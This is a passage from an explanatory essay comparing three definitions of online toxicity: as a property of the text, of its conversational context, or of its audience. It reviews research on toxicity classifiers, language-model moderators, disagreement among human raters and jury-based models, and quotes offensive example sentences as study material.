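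Part of this gap arises because white nationalists can argue for racial separation in polite language, which a measure of rudeness will score low. That score may be correct by Jigsaw's definition, but it would be a poor guide to which account is more hateful. The drag queens' scores are harder to defend. Dias Oliva and colleagues read the tweets and found words that outsiders might take as offensive but that had other meanings in LGBTQ speech.

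### Other languages and countries

A classifier may also fail to recognise an insult because its training data contained too few examples of it. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a score of 0.97, but only 0.10 with the first word replaced by its Hindi equivalent, which Indians commonly use in English posts. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, while the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71.

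Harmless words could have the opposite effect. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

To look for such errors more widely, the researchers collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They picked words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets and inserted them into 33 template sentences to see how much each word changed the score. They then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of many sentences, but people there found them no more offensive than words that hardly changed the score. They did find local slurs offensive that Perspective only weakly recognised. The pattern was less clear in Nigeria, where people rated some of the supposedly harmless words as fairly offensive.

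Errors can differ between European languages too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nogara and colleagues that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Tests for toxicity classifiers can't always be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents, so it can't be used to check whether classifiers mishandle them.

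### Language models as moderators

Websites are now replacing classifiers like Perspective with language models that follow written instructions. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether the change solves the problem of reclaimed slurs. It compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with four systems built for moderation, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each system judged 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

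None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the community raters, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Systems built for moderation performed about the same as the others. The researchers also gave the systems that accept instructions explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, but this changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the test. Llama Guard doesn't report whether a slur is reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any post it marked unsafe as "derogatory", even though it might have flagged the post for something else, such as sexual content. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, so flagging a reclaimed one could be a correct application of a broad rule. Such a flag is harder to justify under Llama Guard's policy, which covers content that demeans or dehumanises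 people.

The human labels were also uncertain. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 members of the three communities labelled the posts. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Labels with so little agreement don't provide a firm standard, which may partly explain why the systems did worst on posts containing the n-word. The raters came from networks of AI researchers, and the study doesn't treat them as representative of their communities.

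Even so, the audit gives no reason to think that moving to language models has by itself solved the problem of reclaimed slurs. Most of the models it tested date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. It also didn't cover identity terms, dialect or Hindi insults, on which newer models may well do better.

### Faults that better data can fix

The errors described so far support two different objections to text-only classifiers. The first is that developers have trained them badly. "I am a gay man" is harmless in nearly every setting, and the Hindi insult is abusive in most. When a classifier gets such texts wrong, the remedy is more examples of identity terms used harmlessly, more text in Hindi, or raters who know the dialect. The partial success of Dixon and colleagues and the gap between the two BERT models suggest that the choice of data matters a great deal.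 Developers who accept this objection can still treat toxicity as a function of the text, y = f(x), but they need a better f.

The other objection is that identical texts can differ in toxicity, and no amount of training data can teach a text-only classifier to tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 people post the same four words, which include a slur. Six hundred are greeting friends and 400 are attacking strangers. The classifier has to give all 1,000 posts the same score, so the site either wrongly removes 600 or wrongly keeps 400. In general, if a share q of a text's uses are toxic, a text-only rule must be wrong about at least q or 1 − q of them, whichever is smaller. A language model that receives only the post has the same limit, however capable it is.

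Chance and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens with real posts. They asked raters whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur names, and if the author did not. Some answers changed with the author's assumed identity. Perspective's scores were generally closer to the answers for an outsider, except for the b-word. But raters agreed little under either assumption (alpha was 0.18 for a member and 0.15 for an outsider), so even knowing the author's identity isn't enough to decide whether a post should be reported.

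A defender of text-only scoring can reply that the score is an average across contexts. Berezin and colleagues allow that existing classifiers may estimate how far a text breaks social norms in an assumed or typical context. For the slur in the example, an ideal classifier would return 0.4, a sensible reason to have a person look at the post. On this view the classifier is still a useful tool, but toxicity is no longer a property of the text. The right average also depends on where people are writing. The same four words might be friendly nine times in ten on a gay forum but hostile nine times in ten on a white nationalist forum.

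The objection applies mainly to short posts, because longer ones usually contain more clues to what the writer means. It doesn't show how many posts are ambiguous in this way, and how much ignoring context matters in practice depends on that number.

### Verdicts on the five test cases

If toxicity is a property of the text, "I am a gay man" is not toxic, since nothing in the words is rude or hostile. Early classifiers gave the sentence a high toxicity score because of their training data, not because of this definition.

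Treating toxicity as a property of the text can also give the right answer on "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", because a reader can recognize the prejudice without knowing anything about the speaker. A classifier that depends on slurs and swearing will miss it. Perspective missed 15% of the implicit insults in HateCheck, even though they are cruder than this one.

If toxicity is a property of the text alone, "Keep the hell out" must get the same score whether it is an order or a film title. A high score wrongly penalises someone who gives the title in answer to a question, while a low score may let a hostile order through.

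Likewise, if toxicity is a property of the text, a message containing only a greeting and a reclaimed slur is exactly as toxic from a friend as from a hostile stranger. Retraining the classifier would only change which of the two senders it treats wrongly, because the fault is in the definition.

On this view, an insult is fully toxic even if its recipient cannot read the language, because the definition does not depend on the recipient's understanding. A classifier may still give the insult a low score, for example if it is in Hindi and the classifier was trained mostly on English.

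## Toxicity as a property of the context

A text-only classifier can't tell a friendly use of a sentence from a hostile use of the same sentence. One remedy is to make the verdict y depend on the context C in which someone posts the text x, so that y = f(x) becomes y = f(x, C). Two identical texts can then differ in toxicity if their contexts differ.

### Kinds of context

The context C includes several kinds of information. Earlier comments can determine what a reply means. "So do I" is harmless after "I love this song" and hateful after "I hate Muslims". The identities of the speaker and the target can matter, since a joke about wheelchair users sounds different when a wheelchair user tells it. Their relationship can matter too. "I hate you" is banter between friends at the end of a board game but frightening from a former partner whom the recipient has asked to stop writing. Each community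 also has norms about how its members may talk, which may be unwritten.

Researchers have mostly studied earlier comments as context, and often only the parent comment, the one a post answers. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most existing systems classify single messages without the parent comment or the rest of the thread.

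### Context as evidence, or as part of toxicity

People who say that toxicity depends on context may mean that context is evidence of how toxic a comment is. On this reading, a comment's toxicity is fixed by what its author was doing when they wrote it, and context helps other people work out what that was. Someone who answered a question with the film title "Keep the hell out" was not giving an order, whether or not a moderator sees the question. A rater who calls the comment toxic because the question was missing has made a mistake.

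People who say that toxicity depends on context may mean that context is part of what makes a comment toxic, rather than a clue to what the comment means. "This is rubbish, start again" might be ordinary in a blunt group of professional programmers and cruel in a class for nervous beginners. Readers in both places understand the sentence in the same way but judge it by different standards. Without a setting, the question of whether the sentence is toxic has no answer, just as 60 miles an hour can't be called too fast without specifying the road.

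What a classifier can do depends on whether context is only evidence of what the writer meant or is part of toxicity itself. If context is only evidence, a sufficiently explicit comment needs none, and a classifier can treat missing context as one more source of uncertainty. If context is part of toxicity, knowing exactly what the writer meant doesn't settle whether the comment is toxic. Most experiments can't separate the two readings, because a rater who changes a label after seeing the parent comment may have learned what the writer meant or may be applying a different standard.

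### What one parent comment changes

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups of raters label the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. One group saw only the comment and produced out-of-context labels. The other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title, and produced in-context labels. Three people in each group judged each comment.

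The labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic in context and four became non-toxic, so the toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. Raters objected to "Pigs Are People Too", for example, only when they could see that it answered a question about a lesbian user. They objected to another comment, which contained the words "Burn a gay?", only when they could not see the parent comment. The commenter was asking how people might misread a flame on a gay pride emblem.

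The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them labeled in context, and trained several classifiers with and without access to the parent comment. They measured how often a classifier ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where chance is 50%. Versions of BERT scored between 73% and 76% without the parent and between 73% and 75% with it. Perspective's score rose from 79% to 82% when the researchers joined the parent to the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant. A modest gain would have been hard to detect, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments with in-context labels were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments.

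Much of the same team ran a larger test. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used 10,000 comments from news sites. Ten raters had already judged each comment alone, and the researchers asked five new raters to judge it beside its parent. They then compared the shares of raters who objected:

δ = share objecting out of context − share objecting in context

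One of the comments was "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale". Without the parent comment, 36.6% of raters found it toxic. Among raters who saw the parent, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", 80% did. So δ is 36.6 − 80, or −43.4 percentage points, and a majority vote changes the label from non-toxic to toxic. Perhaps the parent made it clear that two people were trading taunts. Another reply accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of raters found it toxic without the parent. None did when they could see the parent, which complained that foreigners had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same.

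Across all 10,000 comments, the toxicity score was lower in context for 24.3%, higher for 9.6% and the same for the rest. Most of these changes were too small to affect a majority vote, and the binary label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments.

Context therefore raised the toxic share on Wikipedia and mostly lowered scores on the news sites, although Xenos and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. The communities may really differ. Wikipedia's editors may hide hostility behind polite words, so that readers notice it only when they see the parent comment, while a rude reply under a news story may often be a response to a worse comment.

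But part of the pattern in the news comments is probably sampling noise, because the two groups contained different people and were of different sizes. Suppose one person in ten would object to a comment whether or not they saw its parent. At least one of the ten raters who didn't see the parent would then object 65% of the time, but at least one of the five who did see it would object only 41% of the time. The score would be lower in context for 41% of such comments and higher for 32%, even though context had no effect. For comments that hardly anyone minds, chance alone would make scores fall nearly twice as often as they rose. Xenos and colleagues found that they fell two and a half times as often. Their results are better evidence that the parent comment sometimes matters a great deal than that it usually makes comments look milder.

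### Whole threads

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, made a fairer comparison. They collected three judgements of each of 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset, shown with all the earlier tweets they could retrieve. About three months later, they collected three judgements of each tweet alone from the same pool of raters. Raters called 18% of the tweets abusive out of context and 10% in context.

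Swearing explains much of the drop. In one exchange, a user planned to begin a phone call by asking whether the other person was "fucking handling" an email or "fucking ignoring it". A second user replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Alone, the reply looks aggressive, but in context it is a joke. The correlation between the presence of a swear word in a tweet and the label "abusive" was 0.77 out of context and 0.39 in context.

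Raters who saw the context called 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet in the thread, and 6% when there were six or more. The extra context does not explain all of this difference. Raters who saw no context also called fewer tweets from the longer threads abusive (14%, compared with 20%), so the long conversations were probably somewhat friendlier anyway.

Classifiers did worse on the in-context labels, even with the earlier tweets as input. BERT's F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 on the out-of-context labels and at most 0.57 on the in-context ones. The gap remained when both sets had the same number of abusive tweets. A classifier can predict out-of-context labels fairly well by detecting swear words, so a high score on such labels is weak evidence that it would judge real conversations well.

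Raters can also miss abuse if they lack context. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents the Contextual Abuse Dataset, which contains about 25,000 posts and comments from 16 Reddit forums where the researchers expected to find abuse. Trained raters read each thread in order, discussed every disagreement with an expert, and recorded whether they had needed the earlier comments to decide. They needed earlier comments for 25% to 32% of the abuse labels, depending on whether the target was an individual, an identity group or a group that people choose to join. Some of these comments showed whom "they" referred to, and others showed that a short reply endorsed another person's abuse, as when one user writes of wanting to shoot members of a group and another answers "Go do it!"

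The researchers then trained BERT on the comments alone. It detected 60.1% of the abuse against identity groups that raters could identify from the comment itself, but only 25.3% of the abuse that they needed the thread to identify.

Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful comments, depends on context by definition. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had raters sort 6,846 Reddit comments into hate, counterspeech and neutral. When raters could see the parent comment, 38.3% of the labels changed. One reply suggested that the other user might be an "a\*\*hole" if women treated him badly. Raters called it hate when they saw it alone, but counterspeech when they could see the parent comment, which claimed that women are stupid and full of hate.

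The 38.3% figure is much higher than the 5% in the two studies of ordinary comments, partly because Yu and colleagues searched for conversations containing words from lists of hateful terms. They also used three labels, so a label had more ways to change. Even here, giving classifiers the parent comment raised their average F1 only from 0.58 to 0.61.

### Community norms

All these experiments treat context as part of a conversation. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied the standards of whole communities, using 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 leading subreddits, Reddit's separate forums, over ten months. They sorted the norms behind these removals into three types: macro norms, enforced on most of Reddit; meso norms, enforced in certain groups of subreddits; and micro norms, enforced in only one or a few. A related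 project, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), identified eight kinds of macro-norm violation and sorted more than 40,000 removed comments among them.

A new member can't always learn these norms by reading the rules. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), the criteria that subreddits enforce are diverse and often implicit. The paper tries to recover them from past decisions by training a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, giving the same expression to every classifier, and comparing the scores. This is a simple version of y = f(x, C) in which C is the name of the subreddit.

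Removals are an imperfect guide to what a community considers toxic. Moderators also remove spam and off-topic comments, and a classifier trained on their decisions will learn their habits and blind spots. Members may disagree with their moderators about what is toxic.

Norms give the best support for the idea that context is part of toxicity, because moderators in two communities can understand a sentence in the same way and still treat it differently. The most serious objection is that if a community's norms decide what is toxic, racist abuse isn't toxic on a forum whose members welcome it. One could answer that local norms may add to a general minimum but not lower it. The macro norms are some evidence that such a minimum exists on Reddit. But wide enforcement of a norm doesn't show that the norm is right, and someone still has to decide whether the forum, the platform or the wider society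 sets the minimum.

### Language models that read the conversation

The classifiers in the early experiments were small, and researchers had to redesign them to take in a second comment. A language model can read a whole thread in its prompt. Recent tests suggest that context helps such models, but few of the tests measure how much.

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus, on 4,500 comments, presenting each comment first alone and then with a short description of the video or post it had appeared under. The description raised recall by 12 percentage points on average. Without it, every model missed "Why did they elect a sick person?", which the human raters had labelled toxic. All four flagged the comment when the description indicated that it referred to a Serbian politician who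 had struggled during an interview. Higher recall alone is weak evidence of better judgement, since a model can also achieve it by flagging more comments of every kind.

Context can also come from outside the conversation. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background notes on tweets, many of them hateful but free of slurs, and gave both to a small classifier. The best way of combining note and tweet raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Two other ways lowered it to 0.71, so useful context can still hurt performance if it outweighs the tweet. The notes averaged 78 tokens, and the tweets only 17.

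*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a harder test built from Reddit threads in six languages about events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Fluent speakers read almost 3,000 comments in the context of their threads and judged whether each might be toxic. GPT-4o, also given the threads, reached an F1 of 0.74 in English and 0.77 across all six languages, compared with about 0.5 for informed guessing. It was worse at recognising what a comment implied. In a close study of 47 English comments in which the human raters had found a toxic implication, the model found no such implication in 14.

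The ToxiREX results don't show what context adds, because Schouten and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o without the threads. The results may also overstate GPT-4o's performance. The researchers had used the same model to choose threads that were likely to contain toxicity, so the test excluded any thread in which it detected none. The human raters also often disagreed about which comments were toxic (kappa averaged 0.42).

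A model can be given the whole conversation and still lack information about the community's standards. On GitHub, where programmers develop software together, toxicity often takes the form of dismissive or condescending remarks about a newcomer's work. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gave 898 GitHub conversations to Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. It correctly classified all 696 non-toxic conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute such misses to implicit toxicity that depends on context.

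### Whether context is worth its cost

The practical argument against using context is that it rarely makes a difference. In both studies that showed raters a single parent comment, the majority label stayed the same for about 95% of comments, and context did not measurably improve the classifiers in the first study. Using context would also require a site to process more text and pay raters to read it, though they might still skip it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing more of the thread, raters tended to ignore it completely, so the researchers went back to one parent comment and required raters to say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

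However, a share of all comments is a misleading measure of how much context matters, because most comments are plainly harmless with or without it. In the Wikipedia study, the raters who saw no context marked 11 comments as toxic, including 7 of the 16 that were labeled toxic in context. If we treat the in-context labels as the truth, the accuracy of the raters without context was 94.8%, but their precision was 64% and their recall only 44%, so they missed more than half of the toxic comments. These counts are tiny, and with three raters per condition, some of the changes must be due to chance. Still, the study that people cite to show that context rarely matters is compatible with context mattering for much of the toxicity on a site.

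The 5% figure also comes from random samples and the narrowest kind of context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that context may matter more for sarcasm, for certain topics and for communities that often suffer abuse. Raters in both studies were not told who the speaker was, how the two people knew each other or what the community allowed. The results therefore don't show how rarely context in general matters.

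Even rare errors can be serious if they repeatedly affect the same people, and an average over all comments does not show this. Without context, a moderator is likely to penalise friends who swear at each other, members of a group who use a reclaimed slur, and people who respond angrily to a hateful comment. The moderator is also likely to miss short replies that endorse abuse, which harms the people under attack.

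The drawbacks of using context vary greatly with its kind. A site already holds the parent comment, and showing it to a moderator or classifier reveals nothing new about anyone. The site also doesn't need to fetch it for every comment. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether its toxicity would depend on the parent. Of the 250 comments the model picked, 39.6% were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones.

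Using information about the speaker is harder to justify. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Matters* that adding contextual features, including details of users' accounts, substantially improved the detection of abusive replies on Twitter. But a system that uses account details may judge people by their reputation rather than by what they wrote. Vidgen and colleagues did not look at the profiles of the Reddit users in their dataset, to reduce the risk of including personal information.

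A site that removes comments should at least check the parent comment before it acts on a doubtful reply, since this takes little effort and the errors it prevents are often unfair. The evidence doesn't support collecting personal information about every speaker for the same purpose.

### The five test cases in context

"I am a gay man" is non-toxic in almost any conversation, so a well-trained classifier could classify it almost as well from the text alone as with context. But someone might post the sentence from a colleague's account to expose or mock him, which can count as an attack if the definition of toxicity takes the speaker into account.

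Earlier comments rarely excuse "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", unless they show that a nurse is quoting a patient to complain about him. But if local norms alone decide what is toxic, the comment becomes acceptable on a forum where everyone shares the preference. Anyone who treats toxicity as a property of the context therefore needs some minimum standard that applies everywhere.

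"Keep the hell out," an example from Xenos and colleagues, is the easiest case because a rater or classifier needs no context beyond the question about the film's title.

If toxicity is a property of the context, a reclaimed slur used as a greeting between friends is non-toxic, while the same words from a hostile stranger are toxic. Raters may need more than the thread to tell which case they are looking at. Friendly replies are good evidence that a slur is not hostile, and in the Contextual Abuse Dataset the trained raters agreed more about slurs used without hostility than about any other category (kappa = 0.75). But they knew nothing about the users' identities, so they could have been wrong even when they agreed.

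The verdict on the insult that its recipient cannot read depends on what C includes. If C covers only the conversation and the speaker's intentions, the message is toxic because it is an insult. If C also covers what the recipient understands, the message may not be toxic, as in Berezin and colleagues' Contextual Stress Framework. The formula y = f(x, C) allows either answer because it doesn't specify which facts about the situation belong in C.

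## Toxicity as a property of the audience

Two people can read a comment in the same thread, know the same facts about its author, and still disagree about whether it is toxic. More context won't settle such a disagreement. One response is to define toxicity relative to a reader, much as chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Toxicity y is then a function of both the text x and the reader r, written y = f(x, r), and the same comment can have a different value of y for each reader.

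If toxicity depends on the audience, a single label leaves out who finds the comment toxic. Suppose three raters in ten find a comment toxic. A majority vote labels it "non-toxic", which is true only for the other seven. If the three are the only raters who belong to the group the comment mentions, a moderator would want to know. Jigsaw's definition doesn't specify an audience. In practice the raters stand in for it, so it matters what they believe.

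### Beliefs and ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how ratings vary with raters' beliefs. They showed 641 Americans the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but attacked no group. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about seven attitudes. One of the questions on racist beliefs was whether minorities had become too demanding about equal rights.

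The table gives the correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1) between raters' attitudes and their ratings. A dash means the researchers found no clear correlation.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
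| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

The more strongly raters held racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Part of this is unsurprising, because one post played down anti-Black racism and one question was whether discrimination was still a problem, so some raters were in effect judging their own opinion. The attitudes also overlap too much to count as separate causes. For instance, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70 with conservative politics.

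For posts in African American English, the pattern reversed, but only weakly. Racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings of racism, the correlation with conservatism fell slightly short of statistical significance, and neither predicted how offensive people found the posts.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the gap in racism ratings was larger for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word. Some of these posts also contained swearing, which may explain part of the difference.

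A rater's own race mattered less than one might expect. Black and white raters did not clearly differ in how they rated African American English in either study. In the first study, both groups found the anti-Black posts offensive, with Black raters averaging 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. A company that balanced its raters by race but ignored their beliefs would therefore miss much of the variation in ratings.

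### Identity and experience

Beliefs were likely to matter for those 15 posts. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) used a much broader collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The researchers asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each, so that every comment had five ratings. All five raters agreed on only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot study, so agreement on everyday comments is probably higher.

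They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would call a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who did not consider it important. They were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content, and 0.78 times as high for people who had only witnessed it. If someone who is not LGBTQ+ has a 20% chance of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person has a 29% chance.

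Liberals and conservatives did not clearly differ in average sensitivity. This is compatible with the results on anti-Black posts, because conservatives objected less to prejudice but more to swearing, and these tendencies can cancel out in a mixed collection. Groups with similar average sensitivity may therefore still differ greatly over particular kinds of text.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw found much smaller differences. They formed three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were only about 1.04 times the control pool's, and the African American pool's odds did not differ significantly. The African American pool was more likely than the control pool to label comments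 as threats or identity attacks, but less likely to label them as insults.

The method may have reduced the differences, because raters first had to pass a test on the meaning of toxicity, with their mistakes explained to them. Kumar and colleagues had instead asked people to use their own judgement.

Small average differences can also hide large disagreements in both directions. The African American and control rater pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity group. In one, the writer noted that a killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. In another, the writer complained that people could say anything about minorities but that Republicans drew the line at white women. All five control raters called that comment toxic,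 and none of the African American raters did.

These examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and chance alone would produce some reversals. If raters were evenly split on each of 5,000 comments, two pools of five drawn from the same population would give unanimous but opposite labels on about ten of them. The concentration of disagreement in comments about identity is better evidence that the pools really differed.

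### How much of the disagreement is noise

Raters also misread comments, press the wrong button and change their minds. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) separated this noise from stable disagreement in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They used a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 repeat labels from raters who saw the same comment more than once.

They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Let p be the chance that any one answer departs from it. For a yes-or-no question, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-disagreement, d, is:

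d = 2p(1 − p)

Solving this for p gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Among comments that between 55% and 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This implies that the probability p of a person giving a label other than their primary one is about 0.18. If s is the observed share of toxic labels and t is the share of people whose primary label is toxic, then t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p). With this correction, an observed share of 60% becomes about 65%. The noise had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, but about a third of people still disagreed with the majority.

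Gordon and colleagues then imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority's label correctly, which would make it perfect by the usual measures. But its precision was 0.77 and its recall only 0.49 when measured against each person's primary label. So about half of all individual judgements of "toxic" were about comments that most raters had accepted. Another way of estimating the noise gave 0.81 and 0.62, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

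A real classifier ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one 97.3% of the time when tested against the majority labels, but only 72.6% of the time when tested against each person's stable opinion. The imaginary classifier, which always predicts the majority's label, reached only 73.4% on the second test, so predicting that label better would barely have improved results for individual readers. A classifier that predicted the exact share of people who object to each comment could rank somewhat better, because it would distinguish comments that 60% of people dislike from those that 95% do. But when readers disagree about a comment, a site that has to keep or remove it will still overrule some of them.

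### Models that keep the disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement among annotators is to train a classifier on the distribution of their votes, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Such a classifier can predict that 30% of readers will object, but not which ones.

Another method predicts each rater's label separately. The network processes the comment once, then applies a different final step for each rater. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Davani and colleagues in which such models outperformed standard ones even at predicting a single combined label. However, a crowd worker may have labelled only 20 comments, which is very little data for learning how that person judges toxicity.

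*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method from film recommendation systems to predict how an individual rater would score a comment. Its model represents the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers, and learns to combine them into a prediction. Ratings from people with similar tastes help to predict each other. The researchers trained the model on ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

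A site's owner then specifies a jury, for example one with twelve seats, half of them for women. The system randomly draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. A median of at least 1, or "slightly toxic", counts as toxic.

Suppose the model predicts that Black jurors will give a comment an average of 2.0 and that other jurors will give it 0.6. (The numbers are invented, and real members of a group would differ among themselves.)

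| Black jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.83 | Not toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 0.95 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.07 | Toxic |

Changing two seats reverses the verdict, even though no juror's rating changes. The system can search for the smallest change that does this, which shows an owner how much a decision depends on the choice of jury. The verdict also depends on how the ratings are combined. If each juror instead cast one vote, and only the Black jurors voted "toxic", even the jury in the last row would find the comment not toxic by eight votes to four.

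"Jury Learning" analysed 16 juries designed by moderators from Discord and Reddit. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the juries' composition, because the jury system also used a different, more accurate model.

### Groups and individuals

The same study provides some of the best evidence on how much raters' demographic groups explain their ratings. On new comments, a standard model that made one prediction per comment for all raters predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. The error fell to 0.81 for a model given only the raters' groups and to 0.61 for one also given their individual identities. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement. Some of the rest may reflect raters'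 habits, such as giving everything high ratings, rather than their opinions of particular comments.

Groups still matter for fairness because the standard model was less accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12 points, than for white raters, with an average error of 0.87. Individual predictions reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, respectively.

Kumar and colleagues also gave each participant a personal threshold for Perspective's scores. They reported that this raised Perspective's accuracy at predicting what the person wanted to hide from 37% to 68%, while thresholds for demographic groups reached 44% at best. The figures imply that people wanted to hide only a little over a third of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, making it only slightly less accurate than the personal thresholds.

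A model can only estimate opinions that nobody collected. Röttger and colleagues call labelling that records raters' own views "descriptive", and estimate that a representative picture of opinion on each text takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. The study with 641 raters collected that many ratings per post for only 15 posts. A jury system trained on five ratings per comment has to infer nearly all of its jurors' reactions.

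### From disagreement to "toxic to whom"

The argument for the audience view has three premises: people react differently to the same text, these differences are stable, and no reader's reaction is more correct than another's. It follows that a text can be toxic only to particular readers.

The surveys leave little doubt that people react differently. Studies of repeat labels show that much of the disagreement is stable, but a stable reaction can still be a mistake. In the 2019 experiment on African American English, raters found fewer tweets offensive when the instructions named the dialect. A rater who didn't recognise the dialect would probably have given the same uninformed answer twice, so correcting for noise would not remove the mistake.

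No survey can establish that all reactions are equally correct. People can disagree persistently about whether a defendant is guilty, and some of them are wrong. A defender of the audience view might reply that toxicity is more like being funny, which depends on people's reactions. This is plausible for swearing, since traditional readers can dislike it and others not mind it without either side being mistaken. It is much less plausible for "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", because a reader who sees nothing insulting in that sentence has overlooked what it implies about black doctors.

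### Prejudiced raters

If readers' reactions determine what is toxic, readers' prejudice can make prejudiced comments non-toxic and harmless ones toxic. As with local norms, the comment about black doctors would not be toxic on a forum where everyone shares the prejudice, while "I am a gay man" might disgust most readers of a hostile forum and so count as toxic there. Given the correlation of −0.57, recruiting more raters with racist beliefs would tend to lower the toxicity scores of racist posts. *Jury Learning* concedes that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

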